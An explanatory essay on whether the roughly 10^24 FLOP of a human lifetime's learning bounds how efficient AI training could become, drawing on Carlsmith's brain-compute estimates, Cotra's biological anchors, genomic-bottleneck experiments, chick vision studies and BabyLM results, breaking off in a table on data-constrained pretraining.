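# Human learning as evidence of how efficient AI training could become

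## The argument and the quantities it uses

The human brain is the only known system that learns to do the full range of human intellectual work. A person takes about thirty years from birth to reach peak working ability, and by a common estimate the brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 arithmetic operations in that time. AI forecasters compare that number with the computation used to train AI systems. Many of them have expected training a human-level AI to take at least a million times as much computation as the brain uses, so the comparison raises the question of how much less computation training could need.

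Some people treat the brain as proof that AI could be trained with far less computation, using methods researchers have not yet found. Others treat the brain as a lower limit on the computation training will need, because they assume engineers will at best match what evolution built. A third group expects machines to learn with less computation than people do.

Early forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain, then predicted when such computers would be available. But a fast computer also needs the right program. In modern AI, training produces that program, and it takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and needed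 about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. A forecast therefore needs a biological counterpart to training, and the years from birth to adulthood are one candidate.

### Units and measures

The comparison is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that are stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Because the quantities range so widely, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. A FLOP count leaves out memory and how fast a machine moves data. Carlsmith regards both as just as crucial in practice, and he assumes in his estimates that the machine has enough of each.

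An AI model of the current kind is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training means running the network on example after example and changing the parameters a little each time so that the output improves. Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training one model. It leaves out the experiments that researchers ran beforehand and the use that people make of the model afterwards. Language models learn from text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and for them a simple rule gives the total:

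training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the factor of six in the rule. Each token requires about two operations per parameter on the forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, and four on the backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives a worked example from the European Union guidelines, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, as the rule predicts.

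Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. Researchers measure it by tracking how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance over time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that this amount halves about every eight months.

Better methods and bigger computers both make stronger models possible, and forecasters often want a single measure of the two. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since a reference year. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms.

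People who call the brain an efficient learner may mean that it is compute-efficient, gaining more capability per FLOP of training, or data-efficient, gaining more capability per example or hour of experience. Under the rule for training compute, a model with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 training tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A model that reached the same competence with ten times the parameters and a tenth of the text would be ten times as data-efficient but no more compute-efficient, because the product of parameters and tokens would be the same. The rule also counts a token every time training uses it, so a method that went over a small dataset a hundred times would save data without saving compute. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model takes in, but this alone does not show that the child's learning is more compute-efficient.

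### The human lifetime figure

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task that the brain can. This question is more tractable than measuring the brain's own FLOP/s, which nobody can do because there is no reason to think that neurons do floating-point arithmetic. He consulted more than 30 experts and put most weight on an estimate that starts from the signals between brain cells.

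Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that employed Carlsmith, summarises his estimate as follows. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections across which neurons signal. Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the whole brain would require between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed to reproduce the changes by which the brain learns plausibly falls within the same range, though he calls these changes a significant source of uncertainty. An estimate of the computation used in lifetime learning has to include them.

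Within that range, Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task. He gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. Other methods provide a rough check. One scales up from image-recognition networks to the whole brain, using the share of the visual cortex that does similar work, and gives about 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Scaling up from detailed models of the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20, but Carlsmith trusts those numbers less, partly because the models may use many more operations than the retina's task needs. He describes all of the results as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

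Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned the speed into a total. She supposed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is the human lifetime figure, and it includes every second of those years, even sleep and idleness. Counting from conception would barely change it. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a lifetime range of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. That range spans four orders of magnitude, though people often quote the lifetime figure as if it were a measurement.

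The total, 10^24 FLOP, is modest by AI standards. It is ten times the threshold above which the European Commission treats a language-generating model as general-purpose. Google used more than twice as much, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, to train its 2022 language model PaLM, according to Epoch AI.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (the "TAI" of her title), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute the training would need with the methods of 2020, then projected algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending. Her compute estimate used six reference points from biology, or "anchors". Three start with the brain's speed and extrapolate from the amount of training that neural networks of a given size need. A fourth uses the size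 of the human genome as a parameter count, and a fifth adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. The sixth, the lifetime anchor, is the human lifetime figure, which Cotra raised by about 3 OOMs because engineered learning may be less efficient than the brain's. She gave it only 5 percent of the weight, against 65 percent for the three neural-network anchors. One major reason was that it implied a large probability that companies could already have trained transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said her combined estimate of the compute required spanned about 22 OOMs. She arrived at a date of around 2050. The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that date some twenty years too late, mainly because algorithmic progress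 ran at about threefold a year where Cotra had assumed about 30 percent.

### What one working example proves

Cotra's objection to the lifetime anchor applies to the methods available in 2020. If companies could afford the amount of computation the anchor estimates but had not built transformative AI, those methods probably learned less efficiently than a person does. Her objection does not show what better methods could do, and the argument from human learning covers all possible methods, including those nobody has invented.

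Let M be the least training compute with which any algorithm at all could reach human-level competence. Nobody knows M. But if a brain gets there on the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP, then at least one procedure does, and the least possible amount cannot be larger than the amount in a working example:

M ≤ about 10^24 FLOP

So the human lifetime figure is an upper bound on M. Open Philanthropy's summary uses an analogy to make the same argument about the brain's speed. A builder who wants to know how many bricks it takes to bridge the local river finds an old bridge there with 100,000 bricks in it. The builder now knows that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether fewer would do. Carlsmith says that none of his methods leads directly to a minimum, and that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough for a task than to show that the task strictly requires it.

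An upper bound on M gives a lower bound on how far algorithmic progress could reduce training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that today's best methods would need 10^30 FLOP to produce human-level competence. Algorithmic progress could lower that figure to M but no further. Since M is at most 10^24, the largest possible reduction is at least 6 OOMs. It is exactly 6 only if the brain is optimal, so that M equals 10^24. If the best possible algorithm, still undiscovered, needed only 10^21 FLOP, the largest possible reduction would be 9 OOMs.

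The uncertainty about the brain's speed feeds into the guaranteed saving, though it never turns the minimum into a maximum:

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Human lifetime figure (FLOP) | Removable from a requirement of 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | at least 8 OOMs |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | at least 6 OOMs |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | at least 4 OOMs |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | at least 0 OOMs |

In the last row, which uses the speed that Carlsmith thinks the task is unlikely to exceed, the human example does not guarantee any saving. A saving might still be possible, but the evidence for it would have to come from elsewhere.

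Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) correctly treats human learning as a lower bound on how efficient training could become. It compares the human lifetime figure with 10^29 FLOP for a hypothetical future model and concludes that efficiency could improve by "at least" 5 orders of magnitude. It then argues on separate grounds that training could become more efficient than the brain.

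To get a cap on algorithmic progress from the same numbers, a forecaster has to add the premise that M is at least 10^24, meaning that no algorithm, whatever its training data, is more efficient than the brain. That may be true, but the human example doesn't support it, just as the old bridge doesn't show that nobody could build with 90,000 bricks. Some forecasts, including Cotra's, do cap algorithmic progress, and any cap based on the brain's efficiency needs this premise.

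Even the upper bound depends on its assumptions. It takes the newborn brain as given, and critics object that evolution had already done much of the training and stored the results in the genome. It also counts only compute. A person learns with a body, among parents and teachers, and an algorithm that needed only 10^24 FLOP might need a kind of experience that no developer has collected. Finally, the bound applies to human-level competence. There is no working example of a learner far more capable than any human, so a lifetime of human learning sets no upper bound on the compute needed to train one.

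### Attainable, unbeatable, soon

People often make three claims together about what the brain shows. One is that engineers could eventually match the brain's efficiency and train a machine to human-level competence with about 10^24 FLOP. The bound on M supports much of this claim, but the existence of an algorithm doesn't guarantee that people can find and run it. The claim also needs confirmation from neuroscience that Carlsmith's range is about right, including for learning. Finally, it needs an account of what a newborn brain already contains, and some reason to think that engineers can supply an equivalent starting point and equivalent experience.

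The claim that nothing can learn more efficiently than the brain requires a lower bound on M. A result from physics or learning theory might provide one by showing that nothing can acquire human-level competence with less computation. Without such a result, a forecaster could look for signs that evolution brought the brain close to the best possible design. Studying more human learners only produces more upper bounds. A single machine that used 10^23 FLOP to learn as much as an adult knows would refute the claim, provided that the human lifetime figure is right.

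The human example suggests how much more efficient AI training could become, but not how soon. Reducing the compute requirement by 6 OOMs takes about twenty halvings. That would take 13 years at one halving every eight months, or 40 to 60 years at one every two to three years, the pace Cotra assumed. Judging which pace is more likely requires looking at the measured rate of algorithmic progress and at reasons to expect that rate to hold, slow or jump. Carlsmith warned that even if his best guesses were right, they would not imply that AI as capable as the brain was near.

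Almost any combination of answers is possible. A forecaster can believe, without contradiction, that machines could learn five orders of magnitude more efficiently than the brain and that nobody will get close to brain-level training for fifty years. Another may expect brain-level training within five years and no further gain after it.

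## What evolution supplies before learning starts

The human lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP excludes the evolution that produced the newborn brain, but natural selection can store information about the world just as learning can. If evolution did most of the learning in advance, the figure covers only the last stage, and an engineer who starts from a random network should expect to need more compute. How much more depends on what a newborn inherits and how much compute it would take to find a substitute.

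### How much a genome can hold

The size of the genome limits how much information a child can inherit through DNA. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the genome's length as about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four possible letters, so it carries at most two bits, and the whole genome holds at most about 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes.

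The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome with the brain's wiring diagram. With 10^11 neurons to choose from, naming the one at the far end of a synapse takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

A list of the brain's connections, without their strengths, would take up about 460 terabytes. That is nearly 600,000 times what the genome could hold if every letter in it specified brain wiring.

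Many of the letters in human DNA have nothing to do with the brain. Nobody knows the relevant share, but if it were a tenth, the brain's instructions would fit in 80 megabytes. Some people who expect AI to match human efficiency also subtract the DNA that humans share with chimpanzees. Single-letter differences affect a little over 1 percent of the DNA that lines up between the two species, or about 10 megabytes. Insertions and deletions add to that total, but only part of it can concern the brain. Chimpanzees don't learn algebra, so the inherited difference that lets humans learn it must be small.

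The human genome is too small for children to inherit detailed knowledge. An AI model with 10^12 parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, as much as 2,500 genomes, so no child could inherit anything like the contents of such a model.

A small inheritance can still be very useful, because a short rule can wire up a very large network. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) gives the example of a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which can specify a grid of any size. The paper contrasts humans with *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. A table of all possible connections between those neurons takes at most 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits. The worm can therefore inherit its wiring diagram outright, while humans have to inherit rules for growing one.

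Such rules can include strong biases, meaning preferences for some patterns over others before any data arrive. For example, convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, apply the same small filter to every part of a picture, so they don't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. This bias can be specified in a few lines of code. The genome's 800 megabytes have plenty of room for biases of that kind, and for a learning algorithm better than any that engineers have found.

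### Zador's case for innate structure

Zador thinks inherited structure explains most of what animals do. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and young mice dig like their biological parents even when a mother of the other species raises them. Zador doubts that any undiscovered learning algorithm could account for abilities that appear so early.

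He also gives an evolutionary reason to expect them. He compares two hypothetical species that perform equally well as adults. One has 98 percent of its adult ability at birth, while the other has 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species' young survive that month, and its generations are shorter, so it outcompetes the second. Learning is worth the delay if it leads to better adult performance, as it can when the environment changes within a lifetime.

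In Zador's account, inheritance mostly provides a scaffold for learning. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to form maps is innate, but the map's contents depend on the rat's surroundings. He suggests that innate language circuits may similarly help children learn the words and grammar of whichever language they hear.

Zador's evidence is weaker for the abilities that matter to AI forecasts. He calls humans an outlier, since they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. Evolution can't have prepared anyone specifically for programming or contract law. He suspects language and reasoning were relatively easy to add once the older foundation was in place, because modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago.

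If he is right about the foundation, the comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence than it seems. Humans may have added only a few megabytes to an ape's brain, but an engineer doesn't have one to start from. The safer upper limit on the inherited head start is everything in the genome that concerns the brain, including the parts shared with chimpanzees and mice.

### Compressing a network into a small genome

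Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" could give a much larger network useful abilities before it was trained. They gave each artificial neuron in the large network a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that guide growing nerve fibres. The genome was a small network that took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them, so applying it to every pair produced the large network. The researchers then trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the improved connections, rebuilt the large one and repeated the cycle.

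They measured how well the large network performed before any training of its own. Guessing would score 10 percent on either task in the table.

| Task | Parameters in large network | Compression | Score at "birth" | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

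A network compressed about 3,500-fold started out playing the video game BeamRider almost as well as a trained one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. On two tasks, networks generated this way performed as well as directly trained ones and had much more compressible connections.

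These experiments show that a short code can encode real competence, but the tasks are simple and the compression is still far below the several hundred thousand-fold that a human genome would need. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks could be compressed further, because the minimum size of their artificial genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

On the photographs, a network built from the genome began at a higher score than a random one and then improved along the same curve, as if it had skipped the first part of training. The head start did not make the networks learn faster. An inherited ability to recognise cats would save a learner from having to learn about cats, but it might not reduce the training needed to learn algebra.

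Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. A genome evolved on digits slightly slowed learning to classify pictures of clothing. One evolved on photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying the whole trained network worked equally well, but the genome was 92 times smaller. When the team transferred only the earliest layers, which detect simple visual features, the genome did better than direct copying. Transferring the last two layers did harm. A compact inheritance can therefore speed up later learning if it captures something the tasks have in common.

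### Which parts of the brain learn from scratch

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objects that Zador discusses learning and innateness as if all parts of the brain were alike. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts out useless and becomes useful only by learning. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth and do little or no learning of this kind.

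Byrnes uses "learning from scratch" to describe a system whose outputs at first help the animal no more often than they would by chance. Such a system isn't a blank slate, because the genome still specifies the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. A neural network with random parameters isn't a blank slate either, because its designer has already chosen its architecture and training method.

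On this view, many of Zador's examples don't require inherited knowledge in the cortex. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run. The innate parts can also train the rest of the brain. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born able to judge a good song but not to sing one, and learns to sing by trial and error, using its own judgement as feedback. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly proposes that evolution built many specific cost functions, or measures of error, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

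Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence. Some researchers think the cortex does not control a newborn's movements and takes over only gradually during the first year and beyond. Areas of the cortex that end up handling vision, language or planning look much alike, as one would expect if the same learning algorithm received different inputs. The fine wiring of some regions also seems to be random. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, and Byrnes doubts that the genome could specify the exact connections of each. If their wiring is random, the cells downstream have to learn what the signals mean.

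This evidence isn't conclusive. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think the cortex contains innate specialised modules, and Byrnes isn't sure how many neuroscientists would agree with him. Experiments on babies are hard to interpret, because even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. Byrnes's largest source of confidence is that the hypothesis has helped him explain many other facts about the brain, which is weaker support than a direct test would give.

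### Vision models raised like chicks

Newborn chicks allow a more direct test of how much experience an animal needs, because they can live without a parent and researchers can control everything they see. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses results from 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with a screen at each end. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object, from the old range of viewpoints and 11 new ones, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so the time they spent near each screen showed whether they recognised it. They recognised it from the new viewpoints as well as the old.

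The researchers rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and recorded what a moving agent would see there. They trained convolutional networks on these images alone, starting from random parameters and without labels. Networks trained with five different learning methods scored between 68.5 and 82.6 percent at telling the two objects apart when shown them from new viewpoints, compared with 50 percent for chance.

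The team then varied the amount of built-in structure. Before training, a network with 34 layers scored 76.1 percent, and one with 10 layers scored 60.1 percent. The most successful learning method added 28.8 percentage points to the smaller network's score and only 4.2 to the larger one's. More built-in structure left less to learn, although the smaller network finished ahead, at 88.9 percent.

Convolutional networks have assumptions about space built in before training. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, assume much less. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) found that transformers could also match the chicks, though convolutional networks did 7.3 percent better. In *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), transformers that at first grouped objects by colour learned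 to group them by shape after training on views of a simulated chamber with a single object. They did not learn to do this when the researchers restricted the number of different views.

Most of these models trained on 80,000 images or fewer. If a chick takes in ten images a second and sleeps half the time, it sees that many in about four hours and about 3 million in its first week. By this rough count, the 2023 transformers were at least as data-efficient as the chicks, although they went through their images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. The experiments did not compare how much computation the chicks and the models used.

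The models also had help that the chicks lacked. To score a trained network, the researchers usually added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled pictures of both objects. In a stricter test without labels, transformers of three of the four sizes could still distinguish the objects.

Machines did worse when they had to act as well as see. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (2024), Garimella, Pak and colleagues compared chicks with artificial agents that moved around a virtual chamber and were rewarded for keeping an object large in view. Each chick or agent saw one object on one background, then had to recognise it on new backgrounds. All the chicks succeeded. The agents all failed because they had learned the object and its background as a single pattern. An earlier experiment, *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*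 (2023), found a similar difference when chicks and agents had to recognise an object from new viewpoints.

The successful models show that a learner can acquire one important visual skill from a chick's experience without inherited knowledge of objects, but not that chicks learn it that way. The failed agents used a different training method, so their failure doesn't show that innate knowledge is what they lacked. According to Pandey, Wood and Wood, both sides of the debate accept that genes supply biases for learning, but disagree about whether those biases concern specific things, such as objects and number, or are entirely general.

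### The cost of finding a prior and the cost of using it

In machine learning, a prior is whatever a learner brings to its data. A prior can be short and still take a great deal of search to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes and works at once for anyone who has it, but guessing it may take about 10^38 attempts. Similarly, the genome's small size limits how much information evolution passed on, but does not show that finding that information took little search.

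Suppose a developer spends S FLOP finding a good prior and R FLOP on each training run that uses it. Training n systems then costs

total compute = S + n × R

If S is 10^28 and R is 10^24, the first system takes about 10^28 FLOP. After 10,000 systems, the average has fallen to 2 × 10^24 FLOP per system, and each further system takes only 10^24.

The digit experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues shows the same pattern on a small scale. To find their genome, they ran 500 rounds of training with 10,000 images each, for a total of 5 million image presentations. An ordinary network needed about 1.2 million to learn the task. The search therefore took about four times as much training of the large network, not counting the work of adjusting the small one. After that, any number of new networks could start at 94 percent accuracy without having seen a digit.

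Evolution used an amount of computation, S, to produce the human brain, and each child uses only R, the computation of one lifetime, to learn with it. R also leaves out the computation other people did to work out what the child learns from parents, teachers and books.

This distinction affects the meaning of M, the least training compute that could produce human-level competence. M includes only R, because training compute leaves out earlier experiments. But if an algorithm could contain anything at all in advance, it could contain the finished parameters of a trained model, and M would be close to zero. A useful bound has to limit the size of the starting point, and the genome provides such a limit:

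M ≤ about 10^24 FLOP, for an algorithm and prior that together fit in about 800 megabytes

The limit is approximate because the egg cell and the womb also contribute something, but it holds whether Byrnes or Zador is right about the brain. Their disagreement matters for S. If Byrnes is right, engineers need a general learning algorithm and a set of innate training signals, and he thinks the algorithm is probably simple enough for people to work out. If the cortex depends on thousands of biases that selection tuned one by one, engineers may have to search much longer before they can train anything with 10^24 FLOP.

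Cotra's evolution anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, is one estimate of the compute used in evolution's original search. Engineers have good reasons to expect their own search to need less. Evolution changes genomes randomly and keeps what survives, whereas neural network training calculates which direction to change each parameter. Zador suggests that artificial evolution could be much faster than natural evolution for supervised tasks. Researchers can also copy from the brain, as the designers of convolutional networks did with the visual cortex. None of this gives a figure for S, which is needed to forecast when the first efficient system will arrive.

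### Is pretraining the counterpart of evolution?

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, a stage they call pretraining, and then adjust it with much less data. People often compare pretraining with evolution, because both start with nothing useful and produce something that many individuals can share. If the comparison is right, a newborn resembles a model that has finished pretraining, and the compute used for pretraining should not be compared with a human lifetime.

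Zador defends a milder version. He points out that an artificial network has to learn both what evolution would have supplied and what an animal would learn during its life. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for its training as "supervised learning".

Evolution and pretraining produce very different results, though. Pretraining gives a model French vocabulary and the dates of wars, which people must learn after birth. Zador himself notes that engineers who reuse a trained network for a new task usually keep most of its connections, while animals pass far less information to their young. Pretraining also measures the model's error on every token, whereas natural selection depends mainly on how many offspring each individual leaves.

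In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to a program's code, evolution to the researchers who design and test that code, and a human lifetime to the training run. Training compute excludes the experiments that came before the run, so under this analogy the human figure should exclude evolution. A forecaster who includes evolution's search in the human figure should also include decades of AI research in the machine figure.

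Pretraining does resemble evolution in that a slow process produces a faster learner. A pretrained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, criticises arguments that use this resemblance to predict a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If pretraining were strictly equivalent to evolution, the human lifetime figure would limit only the compute a model needs after pretraining. But evolution's contribution fits in 800 megabytes and a large model's parameters don't, so the human example still shows that learning can start from much less than a pretrained model.

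Part of every pretraining run probably goes into rediscovering general structure of the kind evolution supplies, though nobody knows how large a part. The house-number experiment shows, on a very small scale, that engineers can extract such structure and reuse it in compact form. If the same worked for language models, developers could do that part of the training once and skip it in every later run.

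## Human and machine learning compared by data

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion, whereas a 13-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words. A learner can make up for scarce data by doing more computation on each piece of it, so this gap does not by itself show that AI training could become much cheaper, though people often cite it as evidence.

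### Computation per moment of experience

The table compares a brain with an illustrative language model of roughly current size. The model's FLOP per token are based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter. This estimate assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token, which many models don't.

| | Human brain | Illustrative language model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable connections | about 10^14 synapses | 10^12 parameters |
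| Experience | about 10^9 seconds by age 32 | 2 × 10^13 tokens |
| Experience per connection | 10^-5 seconds per synapse | 20 tokens per parameter |
| Computation on each unit of experience | about 10^15 FLOP per second | 6 × 10^12 FLOP per token |
| Words encountered | about 10^8 by age 13 | about 1.5 × 10^13 |

Speech gives a rough way to convert seconds of brain activity into tokens, although a synapse isn't equivalent to a parameter. Someone who talks at three words a second produces about four tokens a second. The model would use 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP to process those four tokens, while a listener's brain does about 10^15 FLOP in that second, roughly forty times as much.

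Over a whole childhood the difference is larger, because the brain keeps working when nobody is talking. By age 13 it has done about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 × 10^15 for every word heard. The model spends about 8 × 10^12 FLOP per word, which is 500 times less. It trains on 150,000 times as many words as the child hears, so its total compute is larger by a factor of

150,000 ÷ 500 = 300

Humans and AI models differ by about five orders of magnitude in training data, but by only about two and a half in compute. The human lifetime compute figure includes all of a child's computation, much of which serves vision and movement.

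Suppose engineers could train a model to learn as much from 100 million words as this model learns from 15 trillion, using 150,000 times as much computation per word. The new model would match the child's data efficiency but require the same total computation as the old one. The extra computation per word might go into repeated passes over the text, practice on imagined examples, or a much larger network, since larger networks generally need fewer examples to reach the same performance.

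### What counts as data

The factor of 150,000 compares only words, and it remains large under a more generous count of human reading and listening. Someone who took in five words every second for a billion seconds, without sleeping, would reach 5 billion words, and the model would still have 3,000 times as many.

When sensory input is counted, a child receives more data than a large language model. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, more than 50 times the text used to train a typical large language model. He assumed that each of the 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second. Koch and colleagues (2006), who recorded from the retinas of guinea pigs, estimated a much lower rate of about 10 million bits a second for a human eye. At that rate, one eye would deliver about 250 terabytes over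 the roughly 2 × 10^8 seconds that a child spends awake by age 12. This is about six times as much data as the illustrative model's text, which takes up 40 terabytes at two bytes per token. At LeCun's rate for both eyes, the child would receive about a hundred times as much data as the model.

Neither the number of visual bits nor the number of words measures useful experience very well. Counting visual bits overstates it, because successive views of the same room are nearly identical and most of the bits are redundant. People who are blind from birth miss nearly all of them and grow up about as intellectually capable as anyone else. A word count understates useful experience, because a child who hears "zebra" for the first time may be looking at one and already knows a good deal about animals. Children can also ask questions and have their own mistakes corrected, while a language model in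 pretraining gets whatever text comes next.

### Models trained on a child's share of data

Researchers can study the gap by limiting a model to the amount of language a child receives. In BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The 2026 edition keeps a limit of ten passes over the data and lets entrants add pictures or use feedback from a larger model.

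The 2025 BabyLM Challenge drew 32 models (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). Its standard training text combines speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, everyday dialogue and a simplified encyclopedia. Some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability. They fell short of that model and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. On a test of everyday world knowledge, they scored only a few points above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Training on about as many words as a child encounters therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn much of English grammar, but not to understand what sentences are about as well as a child does.

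Progress from one year to the next was uneven. In the 100-million-word category, no new entry beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. GPT-BERT scored up to 63.0 on the language tasks, while the best new entry scored 58.4. Many teams tried curriculum learning, in which a model sees easier text first, but changes to the network's design or training objective worked better.

The competition matches models to children in words but not in computation. GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens over ten passes, which took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. A 13-year-old's brain has done over 300,000 times as much. The models' weaknesses could therefore come from too little compute, as well as from poor algorithms or missing senses. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and score in the competition's two text-only categories. But the organisers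 had just capped the number of passes, partly because extra passes had helped teams the year before, and no entry used anywhere near as much compute as a brain.

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 percent of the child's waking time over that period. The network learned to match video frames with transcripts of what people were saying at that moment. Given a word and four pictures, it then chose the right picture 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A fairly generic network can thus learn to link common words to objects from a small sample of one child's life. Matching nouns to pictures is much simpler than holding a conversation, though, and because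 the network was given transcripts, it did not have to pick out words from a stream of sound.

### How much compute a data saving costs

Developers have had little reason to use text sparingly, because new text was usually cheaper than the computation needed to learn more from old text. That is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3 percent a year while spending on pretraining compute quadruples each year. Several teams have therefore studied how to train a model when data are fixed and compute is plentiful.

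The simplest way to reduce the amount of data needed is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments in which up to four passes over a text were almost as good as fresh data, but the gains shrank rapidly after that. Four passes therefore cut the data requirement to about a quarter but don't reduce the FLOP used in training.

Kim and colleagues went further with a fixed set of 200 million tokens. Their baseline was the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. This eventually fails because the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. They first increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times its usual setting. They then trained several models independently and averaged their predictions (ensembling). To measure the benefit,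 they estimated how much more text the baseline would have needed to predict new text equally well. The compute column below is calculated from the model sizes and numbers of passes they used.

| Method | Data saving over baseline | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, 8 passes | 2.09-fold | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Five such models, 16 passes each | 3.75-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP |
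| Extrapolation to endlessly many, endlessly large models | 5.17-fold | unlimited |

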